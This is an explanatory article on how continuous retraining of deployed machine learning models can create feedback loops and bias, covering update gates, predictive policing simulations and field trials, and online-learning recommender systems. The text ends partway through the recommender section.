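# Bias from feedback loops in machine learning models that keep retraining after deployment

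## How a deployed model retrains itself and where bias can enter

A machine learning model is a program that learns its rules from data instead of getting them from a programmer. Banks, employers, police forces, public agencies and online platforms use such models to score, rank and select people. Many of them use continuous retraining, which means they keep updating a deployed model with data they collect while it runs, either on a schedule or as the data arrive. Retraining keeps the model up to date as the world changes, but the version in use today may differ from the one someone examined earlier. Bias can grow during retraining, either because the model's own decisions shape the data for its next version or because new data let it treat groups of people differently.

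A lender, for example, might want to predict who will repay a loan. For each past borrower, it has facts called features, such as income, debts and years in the same job, and a label that records whether the borrower repaid. Training adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function until its predictions fit the known labels as closely as possible. The model can then take the features of a new applicant, whose label nobody knows yet, and output a prediction, such as a 93% chance of repayment.

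*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the simplest way to turn predictions into decisions, which is to approve everyone whose prediction exceeds a fixed threshold. Predictions can be wrong even before any retraining. The causes Baumann lists include errors in the recorded features, missing variables and historical biases that past decisions have left in the data.

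### The retraining cycle

Models lose accuracy as the world moves away from the data that trained them, a process that engineers call drift. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine learning systems, lists several triggers for retraining: a fixed schedule, the arrival of new data, a drop in performance, a marked change in the incoming data, or a manual command. In practice teams often rely on fixed schedules or fixed drift thresholds, according to *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026). Once a trigger fires, an automatic cycle at the lender would run like this:

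1. The system has been logging each applicant's features, the decision and, once it is known, the outcome.
2. A script joins these records into a new training set, often from a recent window only, and sets some aside for testing.
3. The training program fits a new version of the model.
4. An automatic test, the update gate, compares the new version with the one in service.
5. If the new version passes, it replaces the old one, and its decisions start to fill the log.

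Meta runs a similar cycle every night. *Look Before You Launch* (Askari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes LEAP, a model that predicts how fast each of the company's computing jobs would run on each type of hardware and then ranks the hardware. The nightly run trains a new version on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 job attempts, and tests it on a later day excluded from the training data. It then stores the new version and updates a pointer so that the live system picks it up "without a code change". The paper mentions no human approval of the new version and no minimum score it must reach. Although LEAP handles computing jobs, the same process would work on loan applications.

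LEAP is an example of scheduled batch retraining, in which each run produces a complete new version. In online learning, the model instead updates after every new example or small group of examples. This lets it react within minutes, but the operator has no finished version to test before release, and no clean earlier version to restore unless they have kept copies. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) criticises continuously adapting methods for being unable to detect and undo updates that make the model worse.

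A human reviewer could intervene at several points in the cycle. Google Cloud advises stopping the run when data arrive in an unexpected form, so that the data science team can investigate. A reviewer could also approve each version that passes the gate before it replaces the current one, or monitor the new version after deployment and restore the old one if the new one performs badly. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) proposes a monitoring system that keeps an engineer involved in the decision to retrain, because the engineer may know things that are not in the data.

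There are economic reasons to skip these checks. Sadeghian and colleagues built a system that chooses between retraining, alerting a person and going back to the old version, and that tests each new version in a staged release before full deployment. They tested the system on 13 data streams and scored it by the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and reversals. When the penalty for a retraining run was no greater than that for a single wrong prediction, removing the staged release improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. Every error counts the same in these experiments, whoever it affects, so a policy could score better than the alternatives even if its errors were concentrated in one group.

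It is hard to tell how common unattended retraining is. In DataTalks.Club's *Machine Learning & MLOps*, a 2025–2026 survey of data professionals, 48% of respondents do not retrain their models, 28% retrain when performance drops, 20% on a schedule, and 4% use continuous or online learning. Only 7% report advanced practices, a category that includes automated retraining, and 30% do not monitor their models in production. The figures are rough, since DataTalks.Club's *Respondent Demographics* covers only 79 people. ethical.institute's *The State of Production ML in 2025*, with 135 responses, has no question on retraining, but 84% of its respondents have tooling for automatic deployment and only 31% use staged releases to a small share of traffic.

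Only a minority of teams thus seem to leave retraining unattended, but the number of teams is a poor guide to the number of people affected, because one large platform can reach more people than hundreds of small firms. Weak oversight seems more widespread. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners. Many still monitor by hand, and respondents want better tools for monitoring fairness. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most production models had no monitoring.

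### What the update gate can miss

Where nobody reviews new versions, only an automated check can stop a harmful update. Google Cloud's basic rule is that a new version should perform better than the current one before it goes live. If "better" means higher overall accuracy, a harmful update can still pass.

Suppose that a model serves 1,000 users, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and is right for 90% of each. An update raises accuracy for the majority to 92% and lowers it for the minority to 78%. Overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by group size:

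0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 78% = 90.6%

Total accuracy rises from 90% to 90.6%, so the gate accepts the update. Errors in the majority fall from 90 to 72, while errors in the minority rise from 10 to 22. With this split, each percentage point gained in the majority can offset a loss of almost nine points in the minority. Askari and colleagues state the same weighting for LEAP, where frequent job types count for more than rare ones. The damage can also accumulate, because the gate will compare the next candidate with the version it just accepted, which is only 78% accurate on the minority.

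Hospital data give some idea of how often this matters. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used records of 1.74 million operations on US military veterans. They trained models on the 2013 cases to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. Over the following ten years of data, they updated a model whenever its calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, got worse across the whole patient population. The results varied:

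- In the readmission model, the updates brought the accuracy gap between women and men back to near its original size.
- In the pneumonia model, accuracy had fallen faster for Black patients than for white patients. Updating helped both groups but did not close the gap that had opened.
- Calibration in the pneumonia model had worsened for men and not for women, which made the two groups more alike. The updates then helped men more and kept the difference between the sexes from shrinking.

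Davis and colleagues think the last result probably arose because the data included far more operations on men (about 1.58 million) than on women (159,000). On this evidence, a whole-population test does not consistently harm smaller groups, but the operator cannot control how it affects them. The updates in the study only corrected the models' predicted risks, so full retraining, which can change how a model uses every feature, might have different effects.

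The obvious fix is to test each group separately, and Google Cloud recommends checking that performance is consistent across segments of the data, such as customer regions. This is difficult for small groups. With 100 test cases and a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about three points in either direction. A test of this size would probably catch a fall to 78% but could easily miss a fall to 87%. The operator also has to know who belongs to which group, and many operators do not record this.

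Even a test by group can miss bias if the test cases come from past decisions. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) note in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that developers usually split logged cases at random into training and test sets, so past decisions can distort both. Our lender has repayment records only for applicants whom an earlier version of the model approved. If the new version underrates a kind of applicant whom the earlier version also rejected, the test won't detect the error because its data includes no such applicants.

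### When retraining becomes a feedback loop

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described this dependence on past decisions. They distinguished direct feedback loops, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data, from hidden ones. They considered bandit algorithms, which choose actions partly to learn from the results, the theoretically correct remedy, but noted that these do not necessarily scale to the number of options in real systems. They also suggested making some decisions at random or shielding part of the data from the model's influence.

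In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. One might choose the products on a web page while the other chooses the reviews beside them. A change to either system affects what users click, which then changes how the other behaves. Sculley and colleagues add that loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, as they may when models are rarely updated.

Pagan and colleagues define a feedback loop more exactly, using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of processes that change over time. They treat automated decision-making as a chain that starts when a person comes up for a decision. The person's real characteristics give rise to recorded features and to an outcome. A model turns the features into a prediction, and a rule turns the prediction into a decision. The system is open-loop if influence runs only forward along the chain, and closed-loop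 if the decision also affects an earlier link. That backward influence is the feedback loop. Under continuous retraining, feedback loops matter because the model's outputs change the data on which developers later train or test it.

Retraining creates a feedback loop only if the model's decisions affect the data it later trains on. Suppose a system adds every new case and its outcome to the training set, and this data would have been the same whatever the model decided. The model still changes as it retrains, but Pagan and colleagues class this as an open-loop system with memory. *Production ML systems*, a lesson in Google's machine learning course, gives the example of a model that detects smiles and retrains on a library of stock photographs that is updated every month. The model has no effect on which photographs enter the library.

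The same lesson gives university rankings as a real example of a loop. A high rank attracts more applicants, so the university admits a smaller share of them, and a ranking that rewards selectivity then moves it higher. A useful way to check any system for a loop is to ask whether its next training set would differ if the model had decided differently.

LEAP is in a loop by that test, because its ranking influences where a job runs, and a job yields a speed measurement only for the hardware it ran on. To test the effect of missing records, Askari and colleagues withheld all data on one hardware type at a time from a model about as accurate as LEAP. Accuracy on the missing type fell by 37 points, whereas withholding the same number of random records lowered accuracy by less than two. The loop is weak because the scheduler also has to work with whatever machines are free. In six days of August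 2026, only about 20% of jobs ran on LEAP's first choice, so the log keeps gaining records from hardware that LEAP did not rank first.

Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops into five types according to which link the decision acts on. They checked the scheme against 24 earlier papers.

| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | Speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it and so stop supplying recordings | Representation |
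| Individual | A person's real characteristics | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | Historical |
| Feature | A person's recorded characteristics | Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score | Measurement |
| Model | Which cases enter the training or test data | An employer sees the job performance only of the applicants it hired | Representation |
| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | A borrower rated as risky pays a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely | Measurement |

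Representation bias means the data do not reflect the population the model will act on. Measurement bias means the recorded features or labels track the real trait less closely for some people than for others. Historical bias means earlier unfair treatment helped shape the world the data describe, even if the data describe it correctly.

These differences affect the choice of remedy. An employer could counter a model loop by hiring some applicants whom the model rates poorly and recording how they do, but more records will not undo a change in people's real circumstances. Several loops can run at once, and lending can contain all five. People may also respond strategically, for instance by opening extra credit lines to improve their recorded features without becoming better able to repay.

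The terms "positive" and "negative" feedback loop are misleading because people use them in two senses. In systems theory, a positive loop amplifies a change and a negative loop dampens it. Elsewhere, the words refer to good and bad effects. Pagan and colleagues cite a survey that uses "negative feedback loop" to describe how prison cuts people off from finance and so raises reoffending. An engineer would call this loop positive because it reinforces itself. A positive loop does not always grow out of control, since limits elsewhere in the system can stop the amplification.

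Pagan and colleagues ask whether the system settles into a stable state and whether that state is desirable. Retraining may lead to a stable point, where the model fits the data that its own use produces, so further retraining no longer changes it. Such a model can look excellent in every test and still be unfair. A loop can also reduce bias, as in one of their simulations of a recommender system, where new observations gradually corrected an underestimate of one group's interests.

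### Two routes, and the difference between bias and discrimination

Continuous retraining can disadvantage a protected group, meaning people who share a trait, such as sex, ethnicity or nationality, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. One way this can happen is through a feedback loop, in which the model's decisions determine which cases the operator observes, or change the cases themselves, and the next version learns from the resulting data.

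The other route does not require a feedback loop, so bias can enter this way even if every case enters the training set regardless of the decision. New data may include a person's group or a proxy for it, which is a seemingly neutral feature, such as a postcode, that correlates with group membership. If the new feature improves the fit to the labels, training will give it weight, and a gate on overall accuracy will favour the version that uses it.

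Each route needs its own checks. Random decisions can reveal what happens to people the model would have rejected, but they don't stop the model from using a postcode. Deleting the postcode doesn't help applicants the lender has no records on. Leaving out the protected trait may not prevent bias either. Davis and colleagues excluded race and ethnicity from their models' features, but the accuracy gap between Black and white patients still grew in the pneumonia model.

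Statistical bias is a systematic tendency for estimates to be too high or too low. It need not involve people. A version of LEAP that always underrated one make of chip would be biased, but it would break no discrimination law. Unlawful discrimination is a legal finding. Broadly, it concerns whether people in a protected group are treated worse, or fare worse under a common rule, without a justification the law accepts. The details depend on the country and the field.

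A model can therefore be accurate and still discriminate. If women and men differ in average insurance claims, a model that uses sex may predict claims better, but legislators may still forbid using it. A model can also be accurate at predicting the wrong thing. Baumann describes an American health care algorithm that used patients' past costs as a measure of medical need. It favoured white patients over Black patients, and fewer Black patients received the support they needed.

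No single statistic can settle whether a model is becoming fairer. In the unmodified pneumonia model of Davis and colleagues, the calibration gap between women and men narrowed over the decade while the accuracy gap widened. An auditor could have reported that the model was becoming fairer or less fair, depending on the measure.

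## Predictive policing: patrols sent where patrols found crime before

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, so that police can send patrols there. Most research concerns place-based systems, which rank small areas of a city for each day or shift and update the ranking as new records arrive. One of the largest American vendors is PredPol, whose customers have included the Los Angeles police.

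Crime records come mainly from incidents that officers discover on patrol, such as a drug sale on a street corner, and incidents that victims or witnesses report, such as a burglary. If the software sends patrols to one area more often, they discover more incidents there, which go into the data for the next update even if the area has no more crime than anywhere else. This is a model loop in the scheme of Pagan and colleagues. Reports from residents depend much less on where patrols go, so the loop is weaker when these reports make up a larger share of the records.

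PredPol's published algorithm comes from earthquake research. It assumes that one crime makes others nearby more likely for a while, as an earthquake causes aftershocks. The predicted crime rate in an area at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate, and the sum adds a contribution from each past incident, at time tᵢ. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes an incident triggers, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. The formula does not include race or the number of patrols an area had. An incident raises the forecast by the same amount whether a resident reported it or an officer found it on an extra patrol.

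### Drug records in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) tested this algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. To judge its forecasts, Lum and Isaac needed an estimate of drug crime that did not come from the police. They built a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's census figures, and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each part of the city used drugs.

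Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests in the police records clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each part of the city. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. This disparity does not depend on a feedback loop, because the algorithm reproduced a pattern already in the records.

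To test the feedback loop, the researchers ran a second simulation in which they raised the number of crimes observed at a location by 20% each time the algorithm flagged it, and included the extra crimes in later forecasts. The gap between the predicted rates in flagged and unflagged locations grew wider than in the original run. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how the algorithm responds when patrols find more crime, but not how much more crime real patrols find.

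PredPol has said that it uses neither drug offences nor arrests (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, 2021). The Human Rights Data Analysis Group replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data also included drug incidents that led to no arrest. This reply answers only half of the objection, because police still find most drug crime by looking for it.

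Lum and Isaac also had no forecasts from a deployed system. The Markup's *Crime prediction software promised to be free of biases* (2021) examined such forecasts. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, PredPol recommended patrols in neighbourhoods with three times the Latino population and twice the low-income population of the city average. This comparison cannot show whether PredPol forecast more crime in those neighbourhoods than actually occurred. Lum and Isaac used their synthetic population to check for that kind of error.

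### An urn model of the loop

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained mathematically how such a loop can run away. Their model has one police officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, red for A and black for B. Each day works like this:

1. The system draws a ball at random, and its colour decides which area the officer visits.
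2. The ball goes back into the urn.
3. If the officer discovers an incident, the system adds another ball of the same colour.

The proportion of red balls is therefore both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer visits A tomorrow. Ensign and colleagues want each area to receive a share of patrols equal to its share of crime. They make this easier to achieve by assuming that an officer discovers incidents at the visited area's true crime rate.

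If the two areas have equal crime, each should get half the patrols, but in the model A's long-run share is a random draw from the probability distribution Beta(n_A, n_B), where n_A and n_B are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. The draw is between 0 and 1, and its average is n_A / (n_A + n_B). If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

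More starting records make the result less random but no more accurate. In the Oakland data, the area with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and the next had 379. If crime in the two areas were equal, the first area's long-run share of patrols would average 61.6% and rarely differ from that by more than about three points. Retraining would not correct the imbalance, because each area would add records in proportion to how often it was patrolled.

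If the crime rates differ, even slightly, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Suppose that a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. If x is the share of visits that go to A, its expected share of new balls is

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

With visits split equally, this comes to 47.6%, which is also the correct share for A. But the new records then lower A's share of visits, which lowers its share of the next records. The expression is smaller than x for every x between 0 and 1, so the decline ends only when B receives all the patrols.

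This result describes the limit, which the system may take a very long time to approach. With 100 starting balls of each colour and these two rates, average growth would still leave A with about 31% of the patrols after a million records. Training only on recent records can make the runaway loop much faster, because each new record then makes up a larger part of the total.

#### Adding reports from residents

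Ensign and colleagues then included reported incidents, which arrive from both areas every day wherever the officer goes. They estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day in Oakland's first area and 2.82 in the second. The correct share for the first area is therefore 3.69 / (3.69 + 2.82) = 56.7%. If discovered and reported incidents each have a weight of 0.5, the expected additions to the urn are:

| Officer visits | Added for the first area | Added for the second area |
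|---|---|---|
| First area | 0.5 × 3.69 + 0.5 × 3.69 = 3.69 | 0.5 × 2.82 = 1.41 |
| Second area | 0.5 × 3.69 = 1.845 | 0.5 × 2.82 + 0.5 × 2.82 = 2.82 |

Let x be the first area's share of visits. On an average day the first area gains 3.69x + 1.845(1 − x) = 1.845 + 1.845x, and the second gains 1.41x + 2.82(1 − x) = 2.82 − 1.41x. The mix in the urn stops changing when the first area's share of the additions equals its existing share:

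x = (1.845 + 1.845x) / (4.665 + 0.435x)

Multiplying out gives

0.435x² + 2.82x − 1.845 = 0

The only solution between 0 and 1 is x ≈ 0.599, so the first area ends up with 59.9% of the patrols, about three percentage points too many. Reports reduce the complete runaway to a fairly small error but do not eliminate that error.

Solving the same equation for other weights shows how much depends on the mix:

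| Weight on discovered incidents | First area's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% (correct) |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 75% | 65.7% |
| 90% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 100% |

For crime in general, victims and witnesses account for around 80% of crime reports and police on the scene for about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). If patrols discovered 6% of the incidents in the Oakland example, the first area would end up with 57.1% of the patrols, close to the correct share. The loop should matter most for offences such as drug dealing, where few people call the police and officers find most of the recorded incidents themselves.

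#### The simulations

Ensign and colleagues ran the urn 1,000 times over 1,000 simulated days, starting with 609 balls for the first area and 379 for the second. To imitate PredPol's limited memory, they gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. When the urn used only discovered incidents, the runs moved towards sending every patrol to the first area. When it gave discovered and reported incidents equal weight, the share of patrols sent to each area still settled at the wrong value, but the error was smaller.

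The group also ran 300 one-year simulations of the published PredPol algorithm, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of records. Its forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at 56.7%. Adding reported incidents did not reliably prevent this.

### Correcting for where patrols went

As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues propose giving a discovered incident less weight if a patrol was likely to be there anyway. Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime and an officer finds one incident per visit, but spends 90 days in area A and 10 in area B. The log then contains 90 incidents from A and 10 from B. Inverse-probability weighting counts each observation in inverse proportion to the chance that the system would collect it. Each incident from A counts as 1/0.9 and each from B as 1/0.1, so both areas total 100.

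Their own version discards records instead of weighting them. When the officer discovers an incident, the system draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the two colours differ. In the example it keeps 10% of the incidents from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves nine from each. More generally, if x is the share of visits that go to A, the chances of adding a ball on a given day are:

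- for A: x × (crime rate in A) × (1 − x)
- for B: (1 − x) × (crime rate in B) × x

Both contain x(1 − x), so the ratio between them is simply the ratio of the crime rates. Past patrols no longer affect it.

Reported incidents don't need this filter, so in the mixed case Ensign and colleagues apply it only to discovered incidents and give full weight to reports from the area that had no patrol that day. A police force could add the filter without changing the forecasting software, because the filter only alters the input data. In the simulations, the corrected urns settled at the correct shares. The corrected PredPol forecasts were still noisy, but they fluctuated around the correct share.

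The correction has drawbacks. Discarding removed 82 of the 100 records in the example above. Weighting keeps them all, but a few incidents from a rarely visited area can change the estimate a lot. Neither method helps with an area that never gets a patrol, because it has no discovered incidents to keep or weight. The force would need some exploration, such as occasional patrols in areas with low forecasts.

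The assumption that recorded crime tracks true crime is a harder problem. The correction accounts for how often officers visit an area, but not for what they notice or choose to record there. If officers record twice as large a share of the crime in A as in B, the corrected data will still show twice as much crime in A when the true amounts are equal. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption, the feedback loop remains and their solution may stop working.

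### A field trial in Los Angeles

These results all come from models, but PredPol's defenders can point to a field trial. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) studied arrests in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. The algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days and a police analyst chose them on the others, and the officers did not know which had chosen them. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, and were based on reported crimes, not arrests.

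Across the divisions as a whole, the ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. The p-value was 0.70, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 70% of the time. The mix inside the boxes did not differ significantly either (p = 0.40). But the number of arrests there roughly doubled:

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per reported crime, analyst / algorithm |
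|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% / 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% / 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% / 10.7% |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm's accuracy, since its boxes also contained more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime fell in Foothill and did not change significantly in the other two divisions.

Even if the ethnic mix of arrests stays the same, more people from a minority can face arrest in the targeted places. Across the three divisions combined, arrests in the boxes rose from 82 to 182 for Black people, from 67 to 112 for Latino people and from 20 to 32 for white people. These counts are small, especially for white people, so the test could miss a moderate shift in the mix. But total arrests in each division did not rise significantly, so the algorithm may have changed where arrests happened more than how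 many there were.

The trial is weaker evidence about feedback loops. It compared the algorithm with analysts who may have relied on equally skewed records, so a bias they shared would not show up as a difference. The two methods also alternated within the same divisions, so each could draw on incidents recorded while the other was in use. Semsar, Waters and colleagues object in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) that the trial did not examine where police concentrate after the algorithm has been used for a long time.

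Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and that they could not tell whether arrests were biased under both methods. They also think that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses arrests or offences that leave more to officers' discretion. They disclose in the published version that Brantingham and Mohler are co-founders of PredPol.

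Another objection to the simulations is that patrols may prevent crime. If so, extra patrols would reduce the number of new incidents and lower the next forecast, which would dampen the loop. The field evidence is mixed:

- In Los Angeles, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps at average patrol time, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better.
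- A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction, according to Akpinar and colleagues.
- In Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols.

In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), the Pittsburgh researchers explain that they also chose to forecast offences for which reports depend less on whether police are present. With so few arrests and this choice of offences, their patrols probably added little to the data for later forecasts.

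### Skewed reports in Bogotá

The defence of PredPol therefore relies on reports from the public. These are less exposed to the loop, but they can also be biased, because people in some areas are less likely to call the police. Akpinar and colleagues studied this effect in a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. They used a survey of about 10,000 residents in 19 districts, which asked whether people had been victims of crime and, if so, whether they had told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who reported a crime ranged from 13% to 33% across the districts.

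The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match the survey, then removed crimes at random until the share left in each district equalled the district's reporting rate in the survey. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the remaining data. For each of the next 189 days, they used the model to select the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime, about 5.7% of the city's area.

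A model trained on all crimes, reported or not, chose about the right number of hot spots in each district, but a model trained only on reported crimes did not. Usaquén had the highest rate of victims (18%) and the lowest reporting rate (13%), and it received only 20% of its true number of hot spots. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, received 126%. On average, crime had to be 2.7 times as high in Rafael Uribe Uribe as in Kennedy before the model flagged a square. A simple moving average of past crime counts produced similar errors, so the problem was not specific to PredPol's kind of model.

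Patrols had no effect on the records in this simulation, so it had no feedback loop. Retraining still would not help, because each new batch of reports would have the same gaps.

Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate. This is inverse-probability weighting again, using the chance that a victim reports instead of the chance that a patrol visits. The correction brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the true number, but the model still often chose the wrong squares. A full correction would need a reporting rate for every square, which would mean surveying hundreds of small areas separately. Few cities have even district-level figures. In the United States, rates from the national survey are available only for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas.

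A city without a survey can at least look for suspicious records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas. An unusual profile may justify investigation, but the method does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

It is also hard to predict which groups will suffer from reporting bias. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44% of assaults when they and their attackers were both Black, compared with 25–33% for other racial pairings. A city therefore cannot assume that its Black neighbourhoods report a smaller share of crimes.

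### Simulations with fewer simplifying assumptions

The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) varied patrols, reporting and the visibility of crime together in simulations for its report *Bias in algorithms* (2022). In the first simulation, when two districts had equal crime, no reports from residents and an initial 20/80 split of patrols, a rule that allocated patrols in proportion to recorded crime kept the split at 20/80. FRA then replaced the rule with naive Bayes, a simple machine learning model, which was sending every patrol to the second district after about 40 weeks.

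Even when the two districts started with equal crime and equal patrols, the same model amplified chance differences in the records until it sent all patrols to one district. In ten runs, this was the first district five times and the second five times. It took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one.

FRA also dropped the assumption that the urn correction depends on. When residents reported nothing and crime was easier to see in one district, all the patrols could end up there even if the other district had more crime. Similarly, when one district's reporting rate was more than twice the other's and true crime was nearly equal, the district with less crime received most of the patrols.

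A second simulation covered 25 areas, used a model similar to those used for earthquakes, and sent most patrols to a fixed number of the highest-ranked areas. All areas had the same true crime rate, but five started with 50% more recorded crime than the others. After a simulated year, the estimates for those five had risen and the others had fallen. Even when the starting records were accurate, the model came to exaggerate crime in the highest-ranked areas. This is partly because the allocation rule can give an area with a small lead in the ranking a much larger share of the patrols.

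FRA found that correcting the historical data alone did little. It recommends combining several measures:

- encouraging people to report crime, especially where trust in the police is low
- regularisation, a mathematical restriction that keeps a model from making extreme predictions
- the filter proposed by Ensign and colleagues

These simulations probably overstate the danger in practice, because they assume that a police visit makes detection five times as likely and they allocate patrols without human intervention.

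A police force might not escape the loop by giving up prediction software. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with traditional hot-spot maps in a 300-day simulation of Baltimore. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime there, so k officers detected it with probability 1 − 0.5^k. In half of the eight settings, residents also reported 40% of crimes.

PredPol detected the largest average share of crime in seven of the eight settings. In six, it also came closest to giving Black and white neighbourhoods equal numbers of police relative to their crime. However, its bias grew faster than that of the hot-spot maps, and by the last day a map based on a year of records was detecting the most crime in six settings. In some settings, the bias was towards over-policing white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. The simulation treats Baltimore's recorded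 crimes as the true ones, so it cannot measure bias from unrecorded crimes.

### Prediction in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* described predictive policing as one of the most debated and most misunderstood strategies in its series. In Europe, FRA reported in 2022 that the Dutch police were using a system called CAS nationwide to score squares of 125 by 125 metres. Precobs, a German system that forecasts burglaries, was widely used in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. FRA noted that the draft EU AI Act's requirements on feedback loops did not cover place-based systems.

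American agencies also make predictions about individual vehicles. The US Border Patrol uses AI to search licence-plate records for driving patterns it considers suspicious and to flag cars for stops, according to *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026). The news site 404 Media reported that Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who pull drivers over (carried on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, September 2026). If such a system retrained on the results of its stops, it would learn only about the drivers it had flagged.

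In most forces people still decide where patrols go, and they may make the same mistake as an uncorrected model. González, De Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, tested 182 captains of Colombia's national police. The captains saw the number of crime reports from two fictitious neighbourhoods, could look up the reporting rates, and earned money for identifying the one with more crime. Suppose one neighbourhood has 120 reports and a reporting rate of 75%, while the other has 100 reports and a rate of 50%. The first had 160 crimes and the second had 200, so a captain who chose the one with more reports would be wrong.

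The captains were right 77% of the time when the raw counts gave the correct answer, but only 41% of the time when they had to adjust for reporting rates. Although they could look at the rates for free, 37% did not. In another version, one city began with higher reporting rates, and choosing a city raised its reporting rate in the next round. In that version, 37% of the captains fell into a self-reinforcing pattern of overestimating crime in the same city.

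González and colleagues also gave captains advice from an algorithm that corrected for reporting rates. On average, the advice did not improve the captains' predictions. Captains who already corrected for reporting rates followed the advice, while those who ignored reporting rates tended to override it.

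## Music and video recommendation: ranking that learns from its own rankings

A recommender system is a program that predicts which songs, videos or products each user will choose and shows the most likely ones first. It learns from clicks, plays and skips, many of which are responses to its own earlier suggestions. Bias in these systems often concerns exposure, meaning how often and how prominently an item or person appears to users. A song with little exposure gets few plays, so the next version of the model may learn that few people like it.

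### From a click to a new ranking

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, describe an online learning system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The system represents each user and item by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. A click changes the live model in five steps:

1. One queue records what users do, such as clicking or liking, and another records the features behind each recommendation.
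2. A program joins the two records of the same request into a training example. Someone may buy a product days after seeing it, so the program keeps unmatched features on disk.
3. The training program reads the example as it arrives and updates its own copy of the model.
4. Every few minutes or less, the system sends the live servers the embeddings that have changed since the last transfer.
5. Once a day, when traffic is low, it sends the rest of the model, which changes more slowly.

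Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of frequent updates using seven days of data on advertising clicks. They trained a model on the first five days and kept updating it during the last two. They evaluated it by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Without updates, the AUC averaged about 79.4%. It was 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates and 79.80% with updates every half hour. The gain was much larger in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, where online learning improved the AUC by 14–18% on each of seven days.

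These results explain why platforms want fast updates, but the AUC is measured only on items the system recommended. Monolith also saves memory by storing embeddings only for users and items that have appeared a minimum number of times, because rare ones add little to accuracy. A new video may therefore need some exposure before the model can learn anything specific about it.

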